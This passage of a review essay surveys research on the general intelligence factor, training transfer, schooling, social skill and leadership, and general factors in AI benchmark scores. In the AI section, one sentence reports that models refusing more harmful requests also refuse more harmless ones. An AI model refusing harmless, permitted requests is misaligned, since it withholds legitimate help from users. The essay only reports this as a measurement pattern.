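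The complaint about missing coordination is serious for anyone who wants a theory of how people think. The complaint about splitting general ability into pieces matters less here, because the number of pieces makes a big difference to training. A single successful treatment could improve everything if g is one thing, but if g is a thousand independent things, someone would have to improve a large share of them.

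#### Process overlap

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, is a more structured version of sampling. Some mental processes are used in only one kind of task, such as handling words or shapes. Others, such as controlling attention and keeping a goal in mind, are used in a great many. A person who loses track halfway through will get a long sum wrong and also misread a long sentence, however good their arithmetic and grammar are. In this theory, g results from this overlap and does not itself cause good scores. Tests that depend heavily on the shared processes should then correlate most with other tests, and they often do. For example, repeating a string of digits backwards has a noticeably higher loading on g than repeating it forwards, which relies less on these processes.

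#### Mutualism

Van der Maas had earlier proposed that abilities correlate because they help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated reasoning, and a child who reasons better can work out what more words mean. He borrowed his equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other:

growth of ability i = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

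Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without any help, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability i receives from ability j. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

If a child's limits are 50 for vocabulary and 40 for reasoning, and each ability helps the other with a strength of 0.2, vocabulary ends up at about 60 and reasoning at about 52. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across children, the abilities will correlate at about 0.38 by adulthood. As in Thomson's model, there is no general ability at the start. Van der Maas and colleagues show that if all the links are equally strong, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single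 factor with equal loadings.

Critics of mutualism object that g is already stable at age three, whereas the theory seems to imply that correlations between abilities should build up during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan dispute this premise. Critics of sampling object, among other things, that some very narrow tests load highly on g. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that this evidence is robust and think several of the explanations may be partly true.

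### Why differences between people do not reveal how a mind works

Some chess players are better than others mainly because they have practised more, but this explains almost nothing about how a player chooses a move. Van der Maas and colleagues use this example to separate two questions that people often confuse: how a mind works and why some people do better than others. In their view, the best-known case of this confusion is concluding from the g factor that the brain contains a general intelligence module.

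Shalizi analysed the features of different car models and found a general factor there too. Price, engine size, weight, width and number of seats all go together, so one number that roughly means "bigger" summarises most of the differences between cars. But no part of a car corresponds to that number, and fitting a bigger engine does not make the car wider or add a seat.

Correlations also don't reveal abilities that everyone has to the same degree. If everybody saw equally well, eyesight would not contribute to any correlation between test scores, even though nobody could do a written test without it. Similarly, people could all share a powerful general ability to learn, perhaps Chollet's kind of generality, that never shows up in g because it hardly varies from person to person. So a low correlation between two abilities doesn't prove that they depend on separate mechanisms.

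The effects of training are just as hard to predict from correlations. In the single-factor example, a treatment that raised g by half a standard deviation would raise vocabulary by 0.40 standard deviations, arithmetic by 0.35 and puzzles by 0.30. Ordinary vocabulary lessons might instead raise only the part of the score specific to vocabulary, leaving arithmetic unchanged. Both outcomes are consistent with the same correlation of 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic before training. In Thomson's model, practice that strengthened all 400 elements behind one test equally would raise the other test's score by 40% as much, but practice that strengthened only the unshared elements would not raise it.

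Mutualism implies some transfer, but possibly too little to notice, even when abilities correlate strongly. If people had a hundred abilities and each helped every other with a strength of 0.009, any two would correlate at about 0.46. Yet training that raised one of them by 10 points would raise each of the others by less than one point.

### What happens when people practise one thing

Teachers since Plato have hoped that hard subjects strengthen the mind as a whole, an idea known as formal discipline. *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) describes how the philosopher and psychologist William James tested this on himself in the 1880s. He memorised 158 lines of a Victor Hugo poem at 50 seconds a line, spent many days learning *Paradise Lost*, and then memorised another 158 lines of the Hugo poem at 57 seconds a line. James admitted that he was tired, so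 he asked four students to try something similar, and two of them improved.

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published more careful experiments in 1901. People who practised judging the area of rectangles got better at that but not at judging other shapes. Thorndike concluded that practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two share identical elements. Later research has mostly supported this. People who practise memorising digits don't get better at memorising letters. Inductive reasoning and spatial reasoning correlate moderately, but training in one does not improve the other. This is direct evidence that a correlation between two abilities doesn't guarantee transfer.

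But Thorndike never defined an element, which makes his theory hard to refute. Simons and colleagues also mention results that favour formal discipline. In one study from the 1980s, students' logical reasoning improved more during two years of graduate work in psychology or medicine, which involve a lot of reasoning about probabilities, than during two years in chemistry. The students chose their own subjects, so this was not a proper experiment, but it suggests that general principles transfer better than routines.

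#### Chess, music and working memory

Sala and Gobet pooled experiments in which children learned chess, learned music or practised working memory tasks, and then took tests of other abilities. They found that the apparent benefit depended heavily on what the control group did. A passive control group carries on as normal, while an active one takes up a different new activity, such as sports or drama lessons. The figures below are fractions of a standard deviation, which is 15 points on an IQ scale.

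| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Children taught chess gained the equivalent of about five IQ points, but almost none of the studies had an active control group. Children in a new chess club get extra attention from adults, enjoy the novelty and may expect to become cleverer, and any of these could temporarily improve their scores. An active control group has similar advantages, so researchers can subtract their effect. For music and working memory training, comparison with active controls removed most of the benefit. Working memory training still improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), with an effect size of 0.44 against active controls.

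In the later analysis that found no far transfer, Gobet and Sala put the average effect at 0.12 before corrections. After corrections, the effects in the ten groups of studies ranged from −0.03 to 0.02. They also found that chance explained all the remaining differences between types of training, so there is no sign that music training works while video game training does not.

Meta-analyses disagree about whether the type of control group changes the measured effect of training. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites one in which it made no difference to the overall effect, but the same review still describes the evidence for far transfer as practically non-existent.

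These studies rule out the large benefits that some teachers and companies hoped for, but they don't rule out a tiny effect. In the example of a hundred abilities that help each other, a gain of 0.44 in one ability would raise each of the others by about 0.03. Sala and Gobet estimated the effect of working memory training against active controls at 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.15, which includes 0.03.

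#### Brain training

In 2014 more than 70 scientists stated in an open letter that brain-training games had not been proven to prevent mental decline. A few months later, 133 others replied that many good studies showed benefits. Simons and colleagues examined the studies that the second group and the leading companies had cited as evidence, a selection that should have favoured the games. They found extensive evidence that people improve at the games they play, less evidence that they improve at similar tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distantly related tasks or in everyday life. None of the studies met all the standards that the reviewers thought necessary.

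One difficulty is that people always know which training they have had, whereas patients in a drug trial can't tell a sugar pill from the real drug. Someone who has spent ten hours on memory games can guess that their memory is supposed to improve. Active control groups help only if their members expect similar improvements, and few studies checked whether they did.

Simons and colleagues also explain why a test's correlation with real-life performance is a poor reason to train people on it. Older drivers who do badly on a test of visual attention have more crashes. But giving drivers the answers beforehand would raise their scores without reducing crashes.

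### Why schooling is different

The best evidence that training can improve many abilities comes from ordinary schools. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from studies of more than 600,000 people. Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate its effect. The paper included only studies that tried to correct for this in one of three ways.

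Some studies compared adults who had the same test scores as children but different amounts of education afterwards. Each extra year of education was associated with a gain of 1.2 IQ points. Other studies used changes in compulsory schooling laws and found an average gain of 2.1 points per extra year. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine in the 1960s, but some areas did so earlier than others. Young men from the areas that had already changed scored higher when they entered military service. The remaining studies compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart, and found a difference of 5.2 points.

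The cut-off studies produced the largest figure, but it is the least informative about general intelligence. Many of their tests covered things that schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic, and scores on those rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the others. Nobody had followed the children into adulthood to see whether the advantage lasted. The studies of school laws are more convincing because they found benefits in people as old as 71 and gains of 2.3 points on tests of reasoning, memory and speed that need little outside knowledge.

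The smallest figure may be too high. A test at age 11 is not perfectly accurate, so some children who score 100 are more able than their score suggests. These children are more likely to go to university and to do well on a later test, so a study can wrongly attribute to university an ability they already had. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this objection to the supposed benefit of higher education. The objection doesn't apply to the studies of school laws, which don't rely on an earlier test.

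#### Whether g itself rises

An improvement in IQ could be an improvement in g or the sum of improvements in separate skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell which, because most of the studies they analyzed reported scores on individual tests.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether education raises g in 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and all of whom had taken ten varied tests at about 70. They compared three statistical models. In the first, education raised g, which raised all ten scores in proportion to their loadings. In the second, education also directly affected some of the scores. In the third, which fitted best, education had only direct effects on scores and none on g. This model linked education to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering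 a story. The other three tests all measured working memory, which fits the failure of working memory training to improve other abilities.

This is good evidence that schooling acts on separate skills, but it comes from one group of people, born in 1936, whose amount of schooling was not assigned at random. All three models also fitted the scores well, and the preference for the last one is based on fairly small differences. Simons and colleagues found a similar pattern using a stronger design, a lottery for charter school places in Massachusetts. Pupils who won places improved more in mathematics and English than those who went to ordinary public schools, but not in working memory or non-verbal intelligence.

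Schooling probably improves more abilities than chess does because it covers far more. A pupil spends hundreds of hours a year on reading, arithmetic, science and history, and has to plan, concentrate and explain things in all of them. If Thorndike was right, a broad education should help with many tasks because it contains elements of many tasks. Mutualism would give it a further advantage. In the example of a hundred abilities, raising one ability's limit by one point raises that ability by about 1.1 points, while raising all hundred limits by one point raises every ability by about nine points, because each gain raises the other abilities too. Real abilities surely don't help each other so evenly, but the example shows how broad training could achieve much more than the same method applied to one skill.

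Whether g rises also matters less than it may seem, because a pupil who has become better at seven kinds of task is more capable in practice either way. The difference would become important with a task that school did nothing to prepare the pupil for, where a rise in g should help but separate improvements might not.

### What carries over to machines

The positive manifold gives little support to any of the four views about AI. A real common cause would produce these correlations, but a mind made of a thousand independent parts could produce them too. People sometimes cite g as evidence that practice on hard tasks builds a shared ability, but the correlations don't favor that view over the coverage view, or the reverse.

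The human training experiments are more relevant because developers hope for transfer. They give us reason to doubt that practice on one demanding subject automatically improves general ability. But the people in them were already generally intelligent, whereas a language model might still lack a general habit, such as checking its work, that practice on proofs could teach it. Developers can also give the model millions of attempts, and training can change every number in the network.

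Some human limits may not apply to AI models. Psychologists have failed to raise people's general intelligence by exercising working memory, perhaps because its capacity depends on biology. But engineers can build a model that handles ten times as much text at once or has ten times as many parameters, which might improve all its abilities without any transfer between skills.

The distance between tasks may also be different for a language model than for a person. People see repairing a program and checking a contract as different jobs and learn them in different places. A language model handles both as text and may use some of the same internal steps to follow a definition from one page to another. By Thorndike's rule, the transfer between them could then be large. Conversely, two tasks that people find almost identical might have little in common inside a model.

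Pretraining is more like schooling than like chess lessons, since it covers many subjects at once. The evidence from schools is therefore some reason to expect broad training to produce broad ability, but much less reason to expect the same from later training on mathematics and code alone.

Correlations between abilities in AI systems need separate study, because models vary for different reasons than people do. People have brains of much the same design and differ in their genes and upbringing, while models may differ in size, training text and their developer's budget.

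Transfer is easier to study in machines than in people, because researchers can start with identical copies of a model, give one extra training, and compare it with a copy that had none. But the copy without extra training is only a passive control. Almost any extra training might teach a model to set out its answers properly or work longer before giving up, and either could raise its scores on unrelated tests. To find out whether training on mathematics in particular helps, researchers also need an active control, such as a third copy given the same amount of practice on something else.

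## How far human social and political skill goes with general intelligence

Few of the tests used to derive the general factor (g) involve interacting with another person. Someone can do well at vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles without having to notice that a colleague is upset. Psychologists have to measure social skill separately to find out whether it correlates with those abilities, and they have found it difficult to measure.

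### Tests of emotional intelligence

*An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence* distinguishes tests of emotional performance from questionnaires in which people describe their own emotional dispositions, though both are said to measure "emotional intelligence". Only the performance tests resemble an intelligence test. The most widely used of these, the MSCEIT, tests how well people perceive emotions, use them to aid performance, understand how they develop, and manage them.

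MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, compared 688 college students' scores on emotional intelligence tests with their scores on conventional intelligence tests. The results fitted a hierarchy in which emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities below general intelligence (g), like reasoning or visual processing. Its loading on g was 0.80, so in this model g accounts for 64% of the differences between people in emotional intelligence. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, which introduces a new version of an emotional intelligence test, similarly reports a correlation of around 0.60 between emotional intelligence and other broad abilities, after adjusting for unreliable measurement.

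These figures are high, but they are for a factor extracted from several tests. Any single test correlates less strongly with general intelligence. A model with three separate emotional abilities also fitted MacCann and colleagues' data adequately, and *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* reports that researchers still disagree about whether emotional intelligence is one ability or several.

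Critics also doubt that questions about emotions can have objectively correct answers, and *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place* lists this as one of the two main objections. Test developers have often scored answers against those of the majority or a panel of experts, so a person who understands an unusual colleague better than the experts would lose marks. Someone may also know it's best to let an angry customer finish speaking, but interrupt anyway. Written tests of emotional intelligence are probably more like IQ tests than everyday social skill is.

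### Tests of reading other minds

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people think and feel. The most common test of it in adults is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Test-takers look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Baker and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.24 between scores on this test and intelligence.

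Studies using other tests have produced conflicting results. *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (Navarro, Goring and Conway, 2021) cites earlier work that attributed most individual differences in theory of mind to general intelligence (g). But *Can only intelligent children do mind reading* (Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues, 2008) found no significant relationship between the two in 105 children aged 8 to 11. In one of its two tasks, children predict what another child will expect to find in a misleading container. Most children can do this by the age of five, so the task may have been too easy to separate older children.

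Dodell-Feder and colleagues, in *Using Fiction to Assess Mental State Understanding*, asked adults about the characters in a short story. Those who reasoned better about the characters' thoughts and feelings tended to have higher IQs. Some people also brought up the characters' mental states without being prompted. Among the 65 people with data on this, those who did had no higher IQs than those who didn't. Intelligence may help people work out what someone is thinking once they try, without making them more likely to try, but the sample is too small to be sure.

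*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024) gave several mind-reading tests to 207 young adults and found that most of the correlations between the tests were very weak. A low correlation between one such test and IQ is therefore poor evidence that mind-reading is separate from intelligence, because scores on that test hardly predict scores on other mind-reading tests either.

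### Correcting for unreliable tests

Chance affects every test score, because a person may guess well one day and badly the next. This makes correlations look weaker than they are. Reliability is the share of the differences in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. According to *Mentalising Moderates the Link between Autism Traits and Current Gender Dysphoric Features*, the Eyes Test has a reliability of just over 0.60 in most studies when people take it twice. Reliability can also be measured by how well a test's questions agree with each other. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a review in which this measure ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 across 132 studies and was below 0.70 in most of them. Good IQ tests have a reliability of about 0.9.

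To estimate how strongly two abilities correlate, researchers divide the correlation between the scores by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. If a mind-reading test with a reliability of 0.6 correlates at 0.25 with an IQ test with a reliability of 0.9, the estimate is

0.25 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.25 ÷ 0.73 = 0.34

The variance the two abilities share rises from about 6% to about 12%. This is a substantial correction, but the link remains modest.

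The formula assumes that the errors are random, and it can't show whether a test measures the right thing. The Eyes Test requires people to know words such as "aghast" and "despondent". *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) found that scores on a short version were strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately related to other tests of perceiving emotion. *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences* (Peterson and Miller, 2012), a small study of 42 students, found that verbal IQ helped to predict scores but a test of memory for faces did not. So the Eyes Test may correlate with IQ partly because IQ tests also reward a large vocabulary. If so, 0.34 is too high an estimate of the correlation between IQ and the ability to read people.

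### Experiments with teams

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) measured what individuals contribute to a group. They tested 255 people individually on memory, problem-solving and reasoning about shapes, then randomly assigned each person to several groups of three. They used the members' individual scores to predict how well each group would do on similar tasks. Some people's groups consistently beat the prediction. A person one standard deviation better at helping groups beat their predictions raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as a person one standard deviation better at the task itself.

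This team-player score had a correlation of only 0.045 with IQ, compared with 0.156 with the Eyes Test. The method makes a low correlation with IQ likely, because Weidmann and Deming also used the reasoning test to measure IQ, so adjusting for individual scores removed most of what intelligence contributes. Without the adjustment, a person's effect on the group correlated at 0.374 with IQ and 0.300 with the Eyes Test. Intelligent people help their teams, mainly by being good at the tasks, and some people also help in a way that IQ does not explain.

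Leading a team seems to require both social skill and general intelligence. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams through puzzles in which every follower knew different clues. The leader had to draw out the clues and decide on an answer. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below average solved 10%. Leaders' success correlated at 0.45 with their scores on a test of emotional perceptiveness, and at 0.26 after adjusting for how well they solved similar puzzles alone. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was also among the best predictors of success. Good leaders asked more questions than bad ones but didn't talk more overall.

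In these experiments, everyone on a team wanted the same result. A politician, or a manager trying to get a budget approved, often needs support from people who want something else.

### Political skill and self-report

The standard measure of political skill at work is the Political Skill Inventory, which Ferris and colleagues published in 2005. It covers understanding other people, influencing them, building networks and appearing sincere. People rate themselves, for example on how easily they develop a rapport with others. Ferris and colleagues consider political skill distinct from general mental ability, but the inventory can't provide strong evidence for this, because a weak correlation with IQ may only mean that clever people don't rate their own skill more highly than other people rate theirs.

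People can badly misjudge their own social skill. In *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) studied 555 people who worked in groups of three with one manager each. In half the sessions the managers were the people who most wanted the role, and in the other half they were chosen by lottery. Teams whose managers had wanted the role did 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams with managers chosen by lottery. The managers who wanted the role also tended to overrate their social skills relative to their Eyes Test scores, and those who claimed the best people skills tended to perform worse. Fluid intelligence and skill at allocating work predicted good management.

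The manager experiment measured how well teams performed, but getting the manager's job is also a political achievement. The keen managers got it just by asking, which suggests that the qualities that help people advance in an organisation can differ from those that benefit the organisation.

### Leaders, chief executives and politicians

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. This rose to 0.27 when they corrected for range restriction, an unusually narrow spread of ability within a sample. If a company only hires clever people, intelligence will explain little about which of them become leaders, even if it matters a lot in the wider population. Leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their test scores. People may assume that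 someone in charge is clever, or they may choose leaders who seem clever.

Swedish military records avoid much of the range restriction problem because almost every man had to take the tests at about 18. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) linked the scores of 1.3 million men to their later careers, including 26,000 who became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and higher than 92% in an interview with a psychologist. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability, which supports Barak and Edelman's claim that leaders are not usually exceptionally intelligent.

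In predicting who would become a chief executive, the interview score had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. Interviewers gave credit for an outgoing character, but also for independence, persistence, emotional stability and a willingness to take responsibility, so the score's weight doesn't show how much social skill contributed. The three traits also don't explain who reaches the top, since more than a hundred times as many men in lower management had a better combination of them than the median large-company chief executive. The weight given to height also suggests that companies don't choose their leaders by skill alone.

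*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study Swedish politicians. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability, and members of parliament 0.84, slightly more than the figures Barak and Edelman quoted. Politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, so family privilege does not fully explain their scores. Academic economists and political scientists had higher cognitive scores than the politicians but some of the lowest leadership scores of the groups compared.

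Among Swedish men in general, the leadership and cognitive scores correlated at 0.34. Only men with at least an average cognitive score had the leadership interview, which probably lowers the correlation by restricting the range of scores. But the psychologists saw the cognitive scores before the interview, which may have raised the correlation by leading them to give men with high scores better ratings.

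### Autism and Williams syndrome

Correlations cannot show whether the brain has separate machinery for social life, so some psychologists have studied conditions that affect social and other abilities unequally. In 1985 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith showed children a scene in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another doll then moves the marble to a box. Of 20 autistic children, 16 wrongly predicted that Sally would look for it in the box. Of 14 children with Down's syndrome, 12 correctly predicted that she would look in the basket, although their general mental abilities were lower than the autistic children's.

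This suggests that a specific ability to understand beliefs can be impaired while general reasoning is not. But four of the autistic children passed, and later research found that autistic children with better language are more likely to pass, so those who pass may be reasoning their way to the answer. Some researchers also argue that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, rather than one group lacking an ability. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* reports a link with IQ in a study of 311 pairs of twins, many of them with autism or a related condition. Twins with lower IQs tended to score lower on the Eyes Test, but the link was weaker when the researchers compared twins within the same pair, which suggests that shared genes or upbringing partly explain it.

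Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, appears to show the reverse pattern. People with it usually have a mild to moderate intellectual disability and find it very hard to copy a simple pattern with blocks, yet many are talkative, recognise faces well and are strongly drawn to other people. Psychologists once saw this as evidence that social ability can survive without general intelligence, but many people with the syndrome are sociable without being socially skilled. They trust strangers too readily, struggle to keep friends and do badly on tests like the one with Sally. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith also argued that their brains develop differently from the start, so their good face recognition may not come from an intact, normal mechanism.

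Autism is fairly good evidence that a person can reason well and still have trouble understanding people, but Williams syndrome is much weaker evidence that a person can understand people well without much general ability.

### Children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same physical and social tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The children and chimpanzees got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following pointing and judging what someone was trying to do. The children got about 74% right, but the apes only 33–36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social abilities that let them learn from others, rather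 than being cleverer at everything.

Other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair. The person demonstrating or pointing was always a human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent with them. These advantages could explain much of the difference on the social tasks, but would not explain why the children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical ones.

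The difference between species also doesn't show how abilities vary among people. In a later analysis of the same children and chimpanzees, Herrmann and colleagues found that the children's scores formed separate physical, social and spatial factors, while the chimpanzees' physical and social scores formed a single factor. This is some evidence that social ability is partly distinct in humans by the age of two. The children were too young to show whether it remains distinct or whether the same is true of adult skills such as negotiation.

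### How self-contained these abilities are

Social perception, the ability to tell what others think and feel, is partly separate from general intelligence. If the two correlate at 0.34, people two standard deviations above average in intelligence (about the 98th percentile) will on average be better than about 75% of people at social perception, but nearly a quarter of them will be worse than average. If the correlation is 0.60, the figure for emotional intelligence and other broad abilities, only about 7% will be worse than average. The lower correlation may better fit quick judgements about faces, and the higher one may better fit reasoning about why someone is angry.

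There is much less evidence about persuasion, and it is unclear how far it depends on general intelligence. The closest test in the team experiments was a memory task in which group members usually memorised different material. Weidmann and Deming found that people remembered slightly more when their teammates had higher scores on the Eyes Test, even though the teammates couldn't help them with the answers. They suggest that socially skilled people encourage others to try harder. But this analysis did not adjust for the teammates' intelligence, and motivating a willing teammate is much easier than changing an opponent's mind.

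Political success is only modestly linked to intelligence, but this doesn't mean that political skill is self-contained. A correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership leaves about 93% of the variation in leadership unexplained. Social skill accounts for some of that, but so do ambition, a party's choice of candidates, appearance and luck. Intelligence may matter more for political skill than for political success, because a politician can plan a campaign very well and still lose.

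## Whether AI test scores share a general factor

By treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as mental tests, researchers have found a general factor in several large sets of academic and programming benchmarks. It is usually stronger than the one found in humans. But newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, which would produce much of this pattern whether or not their abilities depend on each other.

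### How the method carries over

The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that score highest on a science exam also tend to score highest on a programming test, those two columns correlate. Researchers then look for the weighted average of all the columns that captures as much as possible of the differences between models, known as the first principal component. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, its share of the total variance is

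share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give a share of one twelfth, or 8%. If every pair correlated at 0.79, the share would be 81%. Some researchers instead report a general factor, which leaves out the part of each score specific to one benchmark, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

Benchmarks are much longer than human tests. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that models don't get tired, so a benchmark can have thousands of questions (MMLU has 15,908), and chance has little effect on the score. Chance weakens the correlations between human tests, so test length may explain some of the difference between the correlations found in people and in models. Federiakin also notes that few benchmarks clearly define what they measure. Two benchmarks with different names may test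 much the same thing.

### How strong the factor is

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, as Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on twelve tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and found one dominant general factor. It accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. They did not call this artificial general intelligence because their tests were rather similar, and they expected a truly general system to do well on spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

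Later studies also found that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks about remembering the properties of listed objects, and the lowest was 0.11, between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu analysed a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. Among the 96 configurations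 with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

The number of further factors researchers find depends partly on their method. Zhu cites a study that used a more lenient rule and found eight. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses 858 individual questions from six benchmarks and extracts several factors, including quantitative reasoning and resistance to common misconceptions. But it uses a technique that forces the factors to be uncorrelated, and Zhu warns that such techniques hide a general factor by dividing it among the others.

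Not every set of AI tests produces a strong general factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, a single factor explains only 47% of the variance and fits the data badly. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did well on some benchmarks and badly on another. This pattern reflects how cautious a company wants its model to be more than how capable the model is.

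### Newer and larger models are better at everything

AI test scores can correlate because studies mix models released years apart, and companies design each new model to beat the last. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 16, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Model size has a similar effect to release date. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters.

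Researchers can adjust for this by predicting each score from a model's size or release date, then analysing only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Kearns used size, while Zhu and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used release date, which is easier to find because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models.

| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
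|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | size | average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | release date | average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | release date | first component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | release date | first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The links between benchmarks weaken in every case, but most remain. Zhu found that the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points.

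Kearns went further and argued that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, compared with only 41% for the largest factor in Kearns's preferred analysis. The preferred analysis added model size, but it also allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale. Kearns found that the second change alone brought the largest factor down to 41%, so size can't explain the drop. The average correlations in the table are better evidence about size, and three quarters of the original correlation remained after adjusting for it.

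These adjustments can remove too little or too much. Two models of the same size, released in the same month, may have had very different amounts of good training data, so adjusting for size and date doesn't fully solve the problem. But if companies have been improving a real general ability over time, adjusting for release date also removes some of that ability's effect on the scores.

None of these studies adjusts for shared training data. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has learned more from this text will know more law, chemistry and programming, even if learning one subject doesn't help with the others. Many models are probably also closely related, since the leaderboard Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures.

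Companies also train towards well-known benchmarks. Preparing a model for all the popular tests will raise all its scores, which strengthens the general factor, but preparing it for a single test can weaken the factor. For example, when NVIDIA gave a model questions based on public benchmarks, the model's science score rose but its average mathematics score hardly changed.

### Whether the factor is getting weaker

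Since September 2024, companies have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If their training mainly improves mathematics and science, scores on other tests should become less closely linked to scores in those subjects.

Krakauer looked for such a change by grouping models by release date and comparing their scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming. The first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released over the next six months, and 64% for later models. But the last period contains only four models, too few for any statistical test on four benchmarks to show whether the fall to 64% was more than chance. The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, comes from comparing eight models with seven. When Krakauer instead added models one by one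 to a single group, the share stayed above 90% throughout.

Benchmarks that have become too easy could also produce this decline. Suppose differences in general ability spread models' scores on each test with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the quirks of each test add a separate standard deviation of 5. Any two tests then correlate at 15² ÷ (15² + 5²) = 0.90, the average Krakauer found in the period with the 92% share. If nearly all new models score close to the maximum, general ability might spread their scores by only 4.3 points. If the quirks still added 5 points, the correlation would be 4.3² ÷ (4.3² + 5²) = 0.43, the average for the last period. A single general ability would still affect scores on every test, but the tests would no longer separate the models well.

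Krakauer also argues that models now gain some abilities at the expense of others. After he removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative. But removing an average tends to produce negative correlations automatically, because a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five equally weighted tests, the remaining correlations will average about −0.25. Krakauer's averaged −0.24, so they are poor evidence of a trade-off. The correlations that were still positive are more informative. They linked competition mathematics to advanced science, and school arithmetic to programming, which suggests that smaller groups of related abilities exist below the general factor.

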